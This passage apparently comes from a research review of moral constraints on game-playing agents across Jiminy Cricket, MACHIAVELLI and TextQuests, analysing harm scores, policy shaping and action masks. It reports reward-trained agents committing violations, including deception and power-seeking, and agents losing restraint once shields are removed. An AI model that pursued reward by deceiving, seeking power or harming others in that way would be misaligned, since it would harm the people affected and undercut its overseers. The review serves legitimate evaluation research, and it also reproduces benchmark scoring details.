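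The oracle version tests more directly whether avoiding harm helps an agent progress. If it did, the oracle version should have done at least as well as GALAD, but it did 64% less harm and completed 6% less. CALM and the reversed, policy-shaping and oracle versions all completed between 3.48% and 3.54%, although their harm scores ranged from 0.45 to 2.35. In these games, the amount of harm an agent did barely predicted how far it got.

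Adding reward shaping lowered completion by 35% and raised harm by 21%. The researchers suggest that an agent struggles to optimise for points and morality together, and that the moral signal adds noise. The size of the penalty may also matter. They set its weight to 10, so if the penalty is 10 times the predicted probability that an action is bad, a probability of 30% subtracts 3 points, which is what many individual puzzles are worth. Hendrycks and colleagues had used accurate labels and subtracted only half a point, and completion hardly changed.

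*Persona Dynamics* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same idea with personality traits. They trained a classifier to judge whether a command reflects a high, neutral or low level of a trait, then raised or lowered the Q-values of matching commands to push an agent towards or away from the trait. They report scores for 15 of the Jiminy Cricket games, averaged over three runs.

| Trait | Average score, pushed towards | Average score, pushed away |
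|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Agreeableness | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Psychopathy | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Machiavellianism | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Narcissism | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The agent without a personality scored 5.6. The agreeable agent scored slightly higher, and the psychopathic agent scored highest. The psychopathic agent's lead over the agent without a personality could be due to chance, because Lim and colleagues ran the same statistical test on eight traits. But there is no sign in the results that an agent has to be morally good to score well.

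Openness had by far the largest effect. Agents pushed towards it visited more places, and in one example, such an agent opened a window and climbed through it to reach a new part of the game. More movement may also explain GALAD's small gain in completion. Movement commands are mostly harmless, so a generator that proposes fewer harmful commands may propose more movement, and an agent that moves more may find more puzzles. Nobody has checked whether GALAD's lists shifted towards movement commands.

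### Three missing comparisons

The published experiments leave out three versions of the agent that would help to explain the 4% gain.

The simplest baseline is a generator trained on both datasets without Delphi's weights or a filter. CMPS+ comes close, but GALAD differs from it by adding Delphi's weights and dropping the CMPS filter. Adding that filter to CALM lowered completion by 0.09 points. If it lowered CMPS+'s completion by about as much, dropping it would explain well over half of GALAD's 0.14-point lead. By this rough estimate, Delphi's weights may account for little of the gain.

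A second version would shuffle Delphi's weights randomly among the training examples. This would keep the same mix of high and low weights but remove their moral meaning. If completion still rose, the moral content could not be the cause.

The third would pair GALAD's trained Q-network with an ordinary generator. The Q-network was trained on few harmful commands, so its estimates of their value may be poor. If it selected them as often as CALM does, GALAD's moral restraint would come entirely from its generator.

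### Later agents with separate moral components

For a later agent, Shi (2025), in *Towards Capable and Ethical Text-based Game Agents*, ran a version of the first missing comparison. The agent, MorAL, saves the attempts in which it earned the most points in the fewest steps and retrains its generator on them. As in GALAD, each command's weight in this training falls as the estimated probability that it is immoral rises. When choosing a command, MorAL also combines the Q-network's preferences with the generator's. Shi tested the agent on 15 games, adding one component at a time:

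| Agent | Harm score | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | 3.35 | 4.96 |
| With retraining on its own best attempts | 3.62 | 7.16 |
| With moral weights in the retraining | 2.81 | 6.78 |
| With the generator's preferences (full MorAL) | 2.11 | 5.83 |

The full agent completed 18% more than CALM and did 37% less harm. The whole gain in completion came from retraining without moral weights, which slightly increased harm. Adding the moral weights then cut harm by 22% and completion by 5%, and the last step reduced both further. A reader who compares only the first and last rows might therefore wrongly credit moral training with the gain in completion.

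The moral weights reduced harm in 14 of the 15 games. Completion fell in 12, although *Zork III*, which has a maximum score of 7 points, accounts for more than half of the average loss. Some of the first gain, from 4.96% to 7.16%, may reflect longer training. MorAL trained for up to 50,000 steps, while CALM's figures are almost identical to those in the GALAD paper, where training stopped at 15,000.

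Shi separated the two effects again in an agent called HuMAL, which learns from people's ratings of its actions. The ratings can update the generator, the moral model that filters its commands, or both. The main experiment covered 10 games and used the benchmark's harm labels instead of human ratings.

| | Moral model not updated | Moral model updated |
|---|---|---|
| Generator not updated | Harm 1.75, completion 6.10% | Harm 0.98, completion 5.90% |
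| Generator updated | Harm 1.63, completion 7.03% | Harm 1.01, completion 6.75% |

Updating the generator raised completion by 0.85 to 0.93 points and barely changed harm. Updating the moral model cut harm by 38% to 44% and slightly lowered completion. With both updates, HuMAL did 42% less harm and completed 11% more than the version with neither. The thesis reports a 73% harm reduction because it divides the difference by the lower score.

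The separation is imperfect because the generator's update also gave less weight to commands with bad ratings. The moral model learned from the same labels later used to score the agent, so the reduction in harm may be larger than it would be with human ratings.

Shi also developed a pruning method that uses no moral criteria. It retrains the generator on successful attempts, then drops commands that the generator gives a low probability. According to the thesis, the shorter lists improved both learning speed and task performance. An agent can evidently benefit from pruning that involves no moral judgement.

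In *Patronus*, Sagar tested a more detailed moral filter that scores actions on five dimensions, such as care and fairness. With all five weighted equally, average completion on five games was 6.29%, compared with 6.55% for CALM. Three other versions weighted the dimensions by the moral views of American liberals, moderates and conservatives, and their completion ranged from 5.82% to 6.43%. All four versions did much less harm per point of progress than CALM, but the filter and the harm score used the same labels.

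Li and colleagues built the moral constraint into the agent's training instead of filtering its commands. Their agent has a second network, which learns from the benchmark's labels to predict how much harm will follow from each action, including harm done later in the game. During training, the agent loses value for predicted harm at a rate λ, which adjusts as it learns:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(M − β))

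M is the predicted harm, β is the level of harm the researchers accept, and α is how fast the penalty adjusts. The penalty grows while predicted harm is above β and shrinks while it is below. An agent can therefore take a slightly harmful action if it prevents worse harm later.

This method comes closer to value learning than GALAD does, because the part of the agent that chooses actions learns to avoid harm. The comparison is also cleaner, because the agents with and without the constraint both chose from commands proposed by CALM. In *Zork I* and *Witness*, the unconstrained agent could reach a higher score but did more harm. In *Suspect*, the two agents scored the same, and the constrained one did less harm.

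## MACHIAVELLI: moral constraints where there is little to search

In the Jiminy Cricket games, an agent has to come up with a useful command before it can score. In MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games, the agent only has to pick from a short menu of options in each scene. If moral constraints raise task scores by narrowing the search, they should raise scores little or not at all in MACHIAVELLI. In a comparison on ten of the games, every constraint lowered the score. This result fits the pruning explanation but doesn't prove it, because the games often reward harm, and a constrained agent would lose those points however short the menu was.

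### Short menus and vast action spaces

Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues (2020) calculate in *How To Avoid Being Eaten By a Grue* that *Zork I* allows about 1.64 × 10¹⁴ commands of up to five words at every step. Even an agent that only fills in the blanks of templates such as "get ... from ..." has about 115 million commands to choose from. Chess and Go offer on the order of 100 moves, according to *Situated Language Learning via Interactive Narratives* (2021).

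A menu removes most of this search but not all of it. Some software for text games can list the commands that would have an effect in the current state. *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2025) reports that in *Zork I* these lists contain only 16 commands per step on average. But the shortest solution takes 396 steps, with up to 51 between rewards, so the agent still has to find long sequences. Small cuts to a menu can also add up. Over ten scenes with four options each, banning one wrong option per scene cuts the number of possible paths from about a million to about 59,000.

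MACHIAVELLI appears to need less searching than Jiminy Cricket. An agent that picks options at random earns 12% of the available points in the ten games discussed below, whereas a random agent in Jiminy Cricket completed only 0.88% even when choosing from CALM's shortlist. The two benchmarks score progress differently, so this comparison is rough. Many scenes in MACHIAVELLI require no decision. Harmful options are also rare. In one set of labelled options, about 100 involved killing and nearly 20,000 did not, so a perfect ban on killing would remove roughly one option in 200.

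### How the benchmark measures harm

Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023). Its labels cover more than 572,000 scenes and 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as killing, stealing and deception. Separate labels record the power the player gains and the harm to other characters' well-being. A given choice always leads to the same next scene, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes, so researchers can look up the consequences of each choice.

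The harm score is the number of violations in a playthrough as a percentage of the average for a random agent. A score of 162 means 62% more violations than that average. A score of 100 is the harm done by an agent that ignores the text of the options, so it is not morally neutral.

The 2023 paper found a trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour. According to the Center for AI Safety's research newsletter *MLSN #9*, agents trained to pursue goals may learn to deceive and seek power. An artificial conscience and prompts about ethics made the agents less harmful but left "ample room for improvement". The newsletter concluded that optimising for performance "naturally trades off safety", nearly the opposite of what Ammanabrolu and colleagues inferred from GALAD. As in the 100-action puzzle, the difference may depend on how often agents must cause harm to earn rewards.

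### Constraining an agent during or after training

The ten-game comparison comes from Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, a paper for AAAI 2026. They trained a separate Q-learning agent on each game for 50,000 steps, rewarding it only with the game's points, and tested it on the same game. They compared these reward-only agents with agents under two kinds of constraint.

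The first constraint is the artificial conscience from the 2023 paper, which penalises harmful options during training, much as CMPS did in Jiminy Cricket.

The second, test-time policy shaping, leaves the training alone and mixes the finished policy with the output of a classifier:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_RL(a) + α P_attribute(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent picks option a. P_RL is the reward-only agent's distribution over the available options, calculated from its Q-values. P_attribute comes from a classifier trained on other games to recognise one kind of harm, such as killing, and is higher for options that look less like that harm. The weight α runs from 0, which uses only P_RL, to 1, which uses only P_attribute.

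Suppose a menu has four options, and the agent gives its favourite a 97% probability and the others 1% each. If the favourite is harmful and the classifier gives it zero probability, the agent still picks it 48.5% of the time when the two distributions are weighted equally (α = 0.5). Averaging them can't rule an option out unless α is 1. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (2018) multiplies the two distributions instead, so an adviser can rule an option out.

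Even when all four options are harmless and the classifier rates them equally, giving the classifier half the weight lowers the probability of the agent's favourite from 97% to 61%. Over ten such scenes, the chance of staying on the preferred route falls from 74% to 0.7%.

### Results on ten games

| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | Violations (random = 100) | Violations per point |
|---|---|---|---|
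| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 8.3 |
| Reward-only | 29.67 | 162 | 5.5 |
| Conscience during training | 27.65 | 106 | 3.8 |
| Test-time shaping, half weight | 15.6 | 100 | 6.4 |
| Test-time shaping, full weight | 11.9 | 95 | 8.0 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 | 6.3 |

The conscience cut violations by 35% and points by 7%, while shaping at half weight cut violations by 38% and points by 47%. The point losses are larger as a share of what training added. Training had raised the score 17.7 points above a random agent's, and the agent kept 89% of that gain with the conscience and 20% with half-weight shaping. With shaping at full weight, the agent ignores points and earns no more than a random agent.

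The oracle here ignores points and uses the benchmark's labels only to minimise violations, unlike the oracle in Jiminy Cricket. Its 13.1 points therefore don't show how many points an agent must give up to play perfectly morally. An agent that learned to score under an error-free ban would give a fairer estimate, but Mujtaba and colleagues did not include one.

Relative harm, measured as violations per point, is misleading here because it makes the reward-only agent look better than the oracle, even though the reward-only agent commits about twice as many violations.

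The totals for shaping and the oracle also understate what these methods can do, because each is an average over agents that avoided only one kind of harm, while the conscience penalised several kinds at once. Full-weight shaping against killing reduced the killing score to 50, compared with 162 for the reward-only agent and 102 for the conscience.

### Steering towards harm also reduced it

Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the classifiers, so that the mixture favoured harmful options. This works as a control. It disturbs the finished policy in a similar way but with the opposite moral aim. For the reward-only agent, the results were:

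| Weight α | Points, steered away from harm | Points, steered towards harm | Violations, steered away | Violations, steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 106 | 108 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 102 | 109 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 99 | 110 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 96 | 110 |

At a weight of 0.2, the agent lost about 35% of its points whether it was steered away from harm or towards it, so moral behaviour cannot explain the loss. Most of the loss probably comes from diverting the agent from the route it had learned.

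More surprisingly, steering towards harm at a weight of 0.2 reduced total violations by almost as much as steering away from it. Each of the ten kinds of violation also became less common when the researchers steered the agent towards it. Even at a weight of 0.8, steering towards harm produced about 80% of the reduction in total violations that steering away did. Nearly all of the 62-point reduction the paper reports at half weight may therefore come from disrupting a harmful policy, which almost any interference would do.

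The classifiers' moral content does matter at higher weights, mainly for the harm they target. At a weight of 0.8, the killing score was 74 when the agent steered away from killing and 144 when it steered towards it. For deception, the scores were 71 and 159, compared with 142 without steering.

The confound here is that an indifferent disturbance seems to reduce harm by making the agent worse at the game, whereas an indifferent ban in the 100-action puzzle reduced harm because the agent found the solution sooner. The most direct control would be an agent that mixes the trained policy with random choices at the same weights, but the study doesn't include one.

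### Why did training under the constraint cost less?

The conscience-trained agent may have found other routes to reward. It trained with the penalty from the start and had 50,000 steps to look for points elsewhere, whereas the reward-only agent had settled on its route before the classifier began to affect its choices. For example, a player who can't rob a merchant in a branching story may be able to earn as many points by working for him.

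Whether a learner adapts in this way can depend on its algorithm. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* describes a case in which following bad advice in one state has bad consequences. Two other kinds of learner learned to avoid the state, but Q-learning kept assigning it a high value because it calculates values as if the agent will be free to take the best action later. The MACHIAVELLI agents use Q-learning, so if their updates also ignored the penalty, they might keep heading for scenes where the most valuable option was off limits.

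The conscience penalises only the options it flags and leaves the ranking of the others alone, while the mixture changes the probabilities in every scene with a choice. When Mujtaba and colleagues applied the mixture to the conscience-trained agent at a weight of 0.2, its points fell by about a third, from 27.65 to 18.3, but its violations fell only from 106 to 104.

Applying the conscience's penalty to the finished reward-only policy would separate the two explanations. If this also lowered points by about 7%, the advantage would come from the form of the constraint. If the drop were much larger, the agent probably did use its training to find other routes. Without that test, the gap between 7% and 47% is weak evidence that the agent adapted.

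### Did the conscience-trained agent learn values?

Mujtaba and colleagues steered the conscience-trained agent back towards harm. Violations of the targeted kind generally rose with the classifier's weight, and some kinds approached or exceeded the reward-only agent's level.

This shows that training with a conscience does not protect an agent against someone who controls its choice of action. The agent may still have learned values, because the classifier partly determines every decision under this formula, and even an agent with a firm aversion to killing would kill more often. To learn about the agent's own policy, researchers would have to observe what it does without steering in either direction.

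The conscience-trained agent's score of 106 might be such a measurement, but Mujtaba and colleagues don't say whether the conscience was still on during testing. If it was on, the score measures the agent and its filter together. If it was off, the agent passed a removal test in games where harm often pays, which is better evidence of value learning than anything in the Jiminy Cricket results. Even so, like the agent that had practised the 100-action puzzle, it may only have memorised a fairly harmless route.

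### Uneven games and inaccurate classifiers

The reward-only agent's behaviour varied widely between the ten games. Its killing score averaged 162 with a standard deviation of 190, so the standard error is about 60, and a different ten games could have produced a very different average. A few games with extreme scores may also explain why steering in either direction reduced harm. An agent that loops through a harmful scene adds a violation on each pass, and a little randomness would break the loop. The paper mentions that loops occur but doesn't say how often.

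The classifiers find most harmful options but raise many false alarms. The classifier for killing catches 94% of the options it should, but judging by its published scores, only about one in nine of the options it flags involves killing. The classifier for unfairness labels only 67% of options correctly. These errors make steering less precise and may send the agent away from harmless options that earn points.

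The games' rewards also limit the conclusions. Mujtaba and colleagues note that some scenes require a violation to make progress and that others offer only violations. The lower scores under a constraint therefore combine any gain from an easier search with the loss of points that only harm could earn, so they can't show how much pruning helped. A cleaner test would use games that have equally short menus but no rewards that depend on harm.

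Language models have since played all 30 test games without any training on them. In June 2026, Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI* page reported violation scores of 92 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 95 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 93 for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Their achievement scores were 134, 86 and 122. Random play scores 100 on both scales. These figures are weak evidence about the models' values because the models saw only the current scene, with no record of earlier events, which makes it hard to pursue a goal by any means, harmful or not. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, the developer's account of the new version, also points out that the original code picks an option at random whenever a model fails to name one, so frequent failures would move a model's scores towards 100 on both scales.

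## TextQuests: the same games played with and without hints

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2025) had 22 language models play the 25 Infocom games from Jiminy Cricket twice, once without help and once with the official hint booklets. The hints make the search easier but leave the model unchanged, so a good measure of its values should come out about the same both times. Relative harm instead fell for every model, typically by about 40%, mostly because the models got further in the games and not because they did less harm.

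### How the models play

The instructions give the model the goal of finishing the game and don't mention morality. At each step the model reads the full history of the game, writes a short explanation of its plan and gives one command. Unlike CALM, it has no shortlist of commands to choose from, so it has to use its own knowledge of language to rule out nonsensical ones. The run ends after 500 steps, or sooner if the model finishes the game. The model can return to any earlier point in the game, as a human player would by loading a saved position.

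In both runs, the prompt includes text from the printed extras that came in the games' boxes, because some puzzles can't be solved without them. In the second run, the prompt also includes the InvisiClues, hint booklets that answer questions about particular puzzles in lines that get gradually more direct. The booklet for *Zork I*, for example, explains that turning a bolt on a dam takes a wrench and that the player must first activate the control panel. The model still has to work out which hint applies and when, because the booklets are not walkthroughs.

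Without hints, no model finished a game. Many got stuck in loops or acted as if they had picked up objects they had never touched. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just typed. *TextQuests* (2025), Hugging Face's account of the benchmark, reports that all the leading models had trouble with the maze in *Zork I*. With hints, GPT-5 finished five games and Claude Opus 4.1 finished four.

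### New measures of progress and harm

Jiminy Cricket measured completion by the games' own points. Phan and colleagues consider those points a poor guide, since they often reward exploration and a player can finish *Moonmist* or *The Witness* without earning all of them. They instead marked checkpoints on the way to the end of each game. A model's progress is the highest percentage of checkpoints it completes at any time in the run, so it never falls.

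The harm score keeps the 2021 labels and severity ratings and adds them up over the run. But a run can now last 500 steps instead of 100, so the totals are much larger than in the older study. Per 100 steps, the 22 models averaged about 3.2 points of harm without hints, close to CALM's 3.13. (The comparison is rough, because CALM started from several points in each game.)

If a model attacks somebody, gets killed and goes back to an earlier point, its measured progress doesn't fall, but the attack still counts as a harmful action. A model that needs many attempts to solve a puzzle can therefore take more harmful actions for the same progress.

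### Relative harm fell for all 22 models

Phan and colleagues report progress and harm separately, so the relative harm below is average harm divided by average progress, both taken from their full table of results. In each cell, the first figure is without hints and the second is with them.

| Model | Progress (%) | Harm score | Relative harm | Change in relative harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.7 → 16.6 | 22.8 → 10.6 | 1.95 → 0.64 | −67% |
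| Qwen 3 Thinking | 15.1 → 29.8 | 16.4 → 10.8 | 1.09 → 0.36 | −67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0 → 18.1 | 21.2 → 12.9 | 1.77 → 0.71 | −60% |
| o3 | 30.9 → 60.4 | 18.7 → 17.2 | 0.61 → 0.28 | −53% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9 → 42.1 | 12.0 → 15.7 | 0.75 → 0.37 | −51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7 → 57.2 | 16.0 → 18.4 | 0.65 → 0.32 | −50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.4 → 60.5 | 16.5 → 19.2 | 0.63 → 0.32 | −49% |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 → 61.4 | 30.4 → 31.4 | 0.97 → 0.51 | −48% |
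| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.2 → 16.1 | 13.1 → 12.1 | 1.42 → 0.75 | −47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 → 68.0 | 19.1 → 22.1 | 0.56 → 0.33 | −42% |
| Kimi K2 | 10.5 → 19.7 | 8.3 → 9.0 | 0.79 → 0.46 | −42% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 → 7.7 | 7.4 → 7.0 | 1.54 → 0.91 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 → 60.6 | 15.9 → 25.6 | 0.69 → 0.42 | −38% |
| Grok 3 | 18.9 → 41.9 | 15.4 → 21.2 | 0.81 → 0.51 | −38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.4 → 31.8 | 11.7 → 16.8 | 0.81 → 0.53 | −35% |
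| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3 → 13.4 | 14.9 → 10.6 | 1.21 → 0.79 | −35% |
| o4-mini | 12.8 → 20.6 | 18.6 → 20.0 | 1.45 → 0.97 | −33% |
| GPT-5 | 37.8 → 70.0 | 17.2 → 21.8 | 0.46 → 0.31 | −32% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.6 → 15.9 | 11.7 → 12.2 | 1.10 → 0.77 | −30% |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4 → 32.2 | 17.8 → 18.2 | 0.79 → 0.57 | −29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 → 37.5 | 11.4 → 15.3 | 0.50 → 0.41 | −18% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2 → 23.8 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 1.01 → 0.97 | −5% |

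Relative harm fell by a median of 42% with hints. Across the 22 models, average progress nearly doubled, from 18.9% to 36.6%, while average harm rose from 16.0 to 16.9. Fifteen models did more harm with hints than without, so their relative harm fell only because they made more progress.

The agent in the 100-action puzzle stopped once it found the solution, but a TextQuests run usually continues for all 500 steps. A model that solves a puzzle sooner therefore has more steps left for later parts of the game, where it can do new harm.

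Hints change relative harm enough to reverse some comparisons between models. GPT-5 has lower relative harm than o3 without hints, but higher relative harm with them. GPT-5 mini with a hint booklet also scores lower (0.37) than GPT-5 without one (0.46). This is not evidence that the booklet gave the smaller model better values, since its hints are about solving the game's puzzles.

### Playing longer raises relative harm

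Phan and colleagues also let five of the models play on to 800 steps. Relative harm rose in all ten comparisons, by 10% to 129%. With hints, GPT-5's relative harm rose from 0.31 at 500 steps to 0.46 at 800. It had also scored 0.46 at 500 steps without hints, so the extra 300 steps cancelled the whole apparent improvement from hints.

The rise came from a steady flow of harm after progress had almost stopped. These are the averages for the five models, counting every run as full length:

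| | Progress per 100 steps | Harm per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without hints, first 500 steps | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Without hints, last 300 steps | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| With hints, first 500 steps | 11.6 | 3.9 |
| With hints, last 300 steps | 1.0 | 3.2 |

In the runs without hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for much of the harm in the last 300 steps. Its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8 while it gained only 2.2 points of progress. Like CALM in *Starcross*, it may have been repeating a few harmful commands.

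Phan and colleagues recommend dividing harm by the number of steps when runs differ in length, which removes the advantage of stopping early. By this measure, GPT-5 behaved worse with the hints, doing at least 4.4 points of harm per 100 steps compared with 3.4 without them. By relative harm, it behaved better with the hints. These results could both be true even if its values did not change.

### Does progress require the harm?

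Some progress in these games requires harm, so the models' extra progress could explain why harm rose for most of them. Harm rose in 10 of the 12 models that gained more than ten points of progress from the hints, and in only 5 of the other 10.

Required harm can't account for most of the total, however. If it did, harm would have slowed along with progress, but it hardly did in the longer runs. The 2021 study also gave its human expert a harm score of 14.12 for full completion. In the runs without hints, 15 of the 22 models exceeded that score but didn't finish any game. Differences in starting points make this comparison inexact, but it suggests that much of the harm was unnecessary.

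If all harm were required for progress and spread evenly through a game, relative harm (harm divided by progress) would stay the same however far a model got, and it would be a fair correction for progress. If harm accumulated only with time, doubling progress in the same number of steps would halve relative harm. The average result is much closer to the second case.

### Could the hints themselves have changed the behaviour?

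Hints shorten the search, but they also steer the player along particular routes. The *Wishbringer* booklet explains that the player can't unlock a certain gate, that the gravedigger has the only key, and that another gate is open. A model that reads this has less reason to force the lock or look for the key. Other hints may point to a theft or a killing that solves a puzzle. Either kind of hint could change the harm score without changing how hard the search is.

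This objection weakens the claim that an easier search caused the whole fall in relative harm. But it hardly supports using relative harm to measure values, since a model that avoids harm because it read about another gate in a booklet hasn't acquired better values either.

More seriously, the booklet might change how willing the model is to do harm. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are the same in both runs, but language models respond to everything in the prompt. Pages of puzzle solutions might encourage a model to treat the other characters as obstacles. Giving each model a booklet of similar length for a different game would help to check this, because it would change the prompt in much the same way without helping with the puzzles.

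Early stopping also favours the hinted runs, because a model can do no more harm in a game once it has finished it. But 12 of the 22 models finished no games even with hints, and relative harm fell for all 12.

### One run per model

Each model played each game once with hints and once without, so chance could explain a change as small as DeepSeek R1's. The large falls in harm for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS 120B may also be partly due to chance, especially if a few games accounted for most of the harm, as *Starcross* and *Moonmist* did for CALM. The paper's summary table lists GPT-5's progress with hints as 71.2% and GPT-OSS 120B's harm as 13.8, while the full results list 70.0% and 12.9, but neither difference changes the conclusion.

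The overall fall in relative harm is much more reliable than the individual figures. Progress rose for every model, so relative harm would have stayed level only if harm had risen by the same proportion. That would have required an average increase of 93%, but harm rose by 5%. However, the 22 results are not independent, because the models faced the same games and hints and several come from the same family.

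CMPS lowered harm itself and left completion almost unchanged, unlike a hint booklet, so the hint results don't show that earlier reductions in relative harm were illusory. But part of GALAD's advantage over CMPS came from higher completion, which any search aid could have produced. This difference is visible only when harm and progress are reported separately rather than as a ratio.

### Total harm and newer models

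The Center for AI Safety, whose researchers helped to develop TextQuests, scores progress and harm separately on its AI Dashboard, a public ranking of leading models. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, performance in text adventures counts towards a model's capabilities, while "TextQuests Harm" is one of six tests in a risk index. This avoids dividing harm by progress, but a model can have a low harm total because it makes little progress. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest harm score of all 22 models, both with and without hints, and reached less than 8% of the checkpoints in each case. The newsletter also describes the test as measuring intentionally harmful actions, but the labels record only what a player did, not why.

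The 2025 scores no longer represent the state of the art, and they don't show whether hints still lower relative harm for 2026 models. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026), a smaller study of *Zork I*'s 1977 predecessor, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with minimal and with detailed instructions. The chatbots earned less than 10% of the points on average, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75 of 350. Detailed instructions didn't improve the results. Advice on how to play apparently did little to narrow the search, unlike the InvisiClues, which address particular puzzles. Gerrits measured progress by score, so the study can't show whether the instructions affected harm.

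The pattern should change as models improve. A model that can finish most of the games unaided has little progress left to gain, so hints would mainly help it finish sooner. Shorter runs would leave less time for stray thefts and attacks, so the harm score itself would fall, as it did in the 100-action puzzle.

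## Masks and shields removed after training

The text-game studies did not clearly report a removal test, in which an agent runs without the constraint it trained under. The test is more common in research on masks that block impossible moves and shields that block dangerous ones. In these studies, agents tended to keep much of their skill at the task after removal but much less of the restraint. In one study, agents trained with a shield crashed more often after it was removed than agents trained without one.

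The test takes little effort to run. According to the documentation of SB3-Contrib, a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, masks are optional outside training, so a researcher can leave them out when testing.

### Why agents learn nothing about masked actions

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied a mask with no moral content. They trained agents to harvest resources in μRTS, a simple strategy game. At each step the agent picks a square on the map to select the unit there, then picks an action for that unit. Usually only two squares hold a unit that the agent can command, and picking any other square wastes the step.

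The agent's neural network gives each action a score called a logit, written l. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(l_a) / Σ_b exp(l_b)

To mask an action, the program replaces its logit with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before it applies this formula. The action's probability then becomes practically zero.

Huang and Ontañón illustrate the effect on learning with four actions whose logits all equal 1. The third action is invalid. Suppose the agent picks the first action and earns a reward of 1. A policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely, then changes each logit in proportion to its gradient. The gradient is 1 minus the action's probability for the chosen action, and the negative of the action's probability for each of the others.

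| | Action 1 (chosen) | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with a mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with a mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The masked action's gradient is zero because the fixed number has replaced the network's own logit. Changing that logit would not affect what the agent does, so training does not adjust it. Huang and Ontañón proved that these gradients are correct for the masked policy, so the agent learns properly as long as the mask stays on.

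Taking the example one step further shows what can happen when the mask comes off. If training adds the masked gradients to the logits once and the researchers then remove the mask, the agent picks the invalid action 23% of the time and each of the two unrewarded valid actions 16% of the time. It has learned to prefer the first action but has learned nothing against the third. (In a real network the actions share weights, so training can still shift a masked logit indirectly.)

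### Large gains from pruning alone

Huang and Ontañón compared the mask with a more common method, which subtracts a small penalty from the reward for each invalid action. They used maps of four sizes and trained each agent four times.

| Map | Chance that a random square is valid | Best score with a penalty | Score with the mask | Score with the mask removed | Empty squares chosen per episode after removal |
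|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.35% | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

A well-chosen penalty did as well as the mask on the smallest map, but on the largest map the mask raised the score from 0.5 to 40. The mask's advantage appeared once useless choices far outnumbered useful ones, as the pruning explanation predicts, and no values were involved. The masked agents also found their first reward within 0.08% of the training time on every map, even though the mask covered only the choice of units and targets and they could still attempt other impossible moves.

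An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so on the largest map the agents wasted about three quarters of their steps after the mask was removed. They still earned 43% of their former score. The wasted steps alone could explain much of the loss, in which case the agents kept most of their skill at harvesting.

Agents trained on the same map with a penalty of 0.1 learned the rule but not the task. They chose no empty squares and scored 0.25. The masked agents had learned the task but little of the rule.

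The masked agents learned something about the rule. After the mask was removed, they chose a valid unit about 25% of the time on the largest map, roughly 70 times the rate expected by chance. Units move during training, so the network may have learned a general tendency to choose squares where units stand. That tendency is useful in the game, but the agents still broke the rule on most steps.

Huang and Ontañón also tried a variant in which the mask controls the agent's choices but the gradients come from the unmasked probabilities. In the four-action example, this lowers the invalid action's logit by 0.25 each time the agent earns a reward for another action. The variant scored between 38.5 and 59.6, though its policy changed more erratically during training. An agent trained this way might have followed the rule more closely after the mask was removed, but they didn't test that.

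### How learning without a mask suppresses useful actions

A mask shortens the list of options, but it can also affect what an agent learns. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that agents without a mask learn to avoid some useful actions before they have a chance to use them.

One example is the "descend" action in *Craftax*, a survival game with 43 actions. It takes the player to the next floor, but only from a ladder and only after the player has killed eight monsters. Otherwise it does nothing, so an agent that tries it early in training learns to try it less often. Because the network uses the same weights in every state, the action also becomes less likely at the ladder, where the agent needs it.

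Zabounidis and colleagues proved a limit on the action's probability at a state s\* that the agent has not yet reached:

π_T(a | s\*) ≤ exp(−K_T) / n

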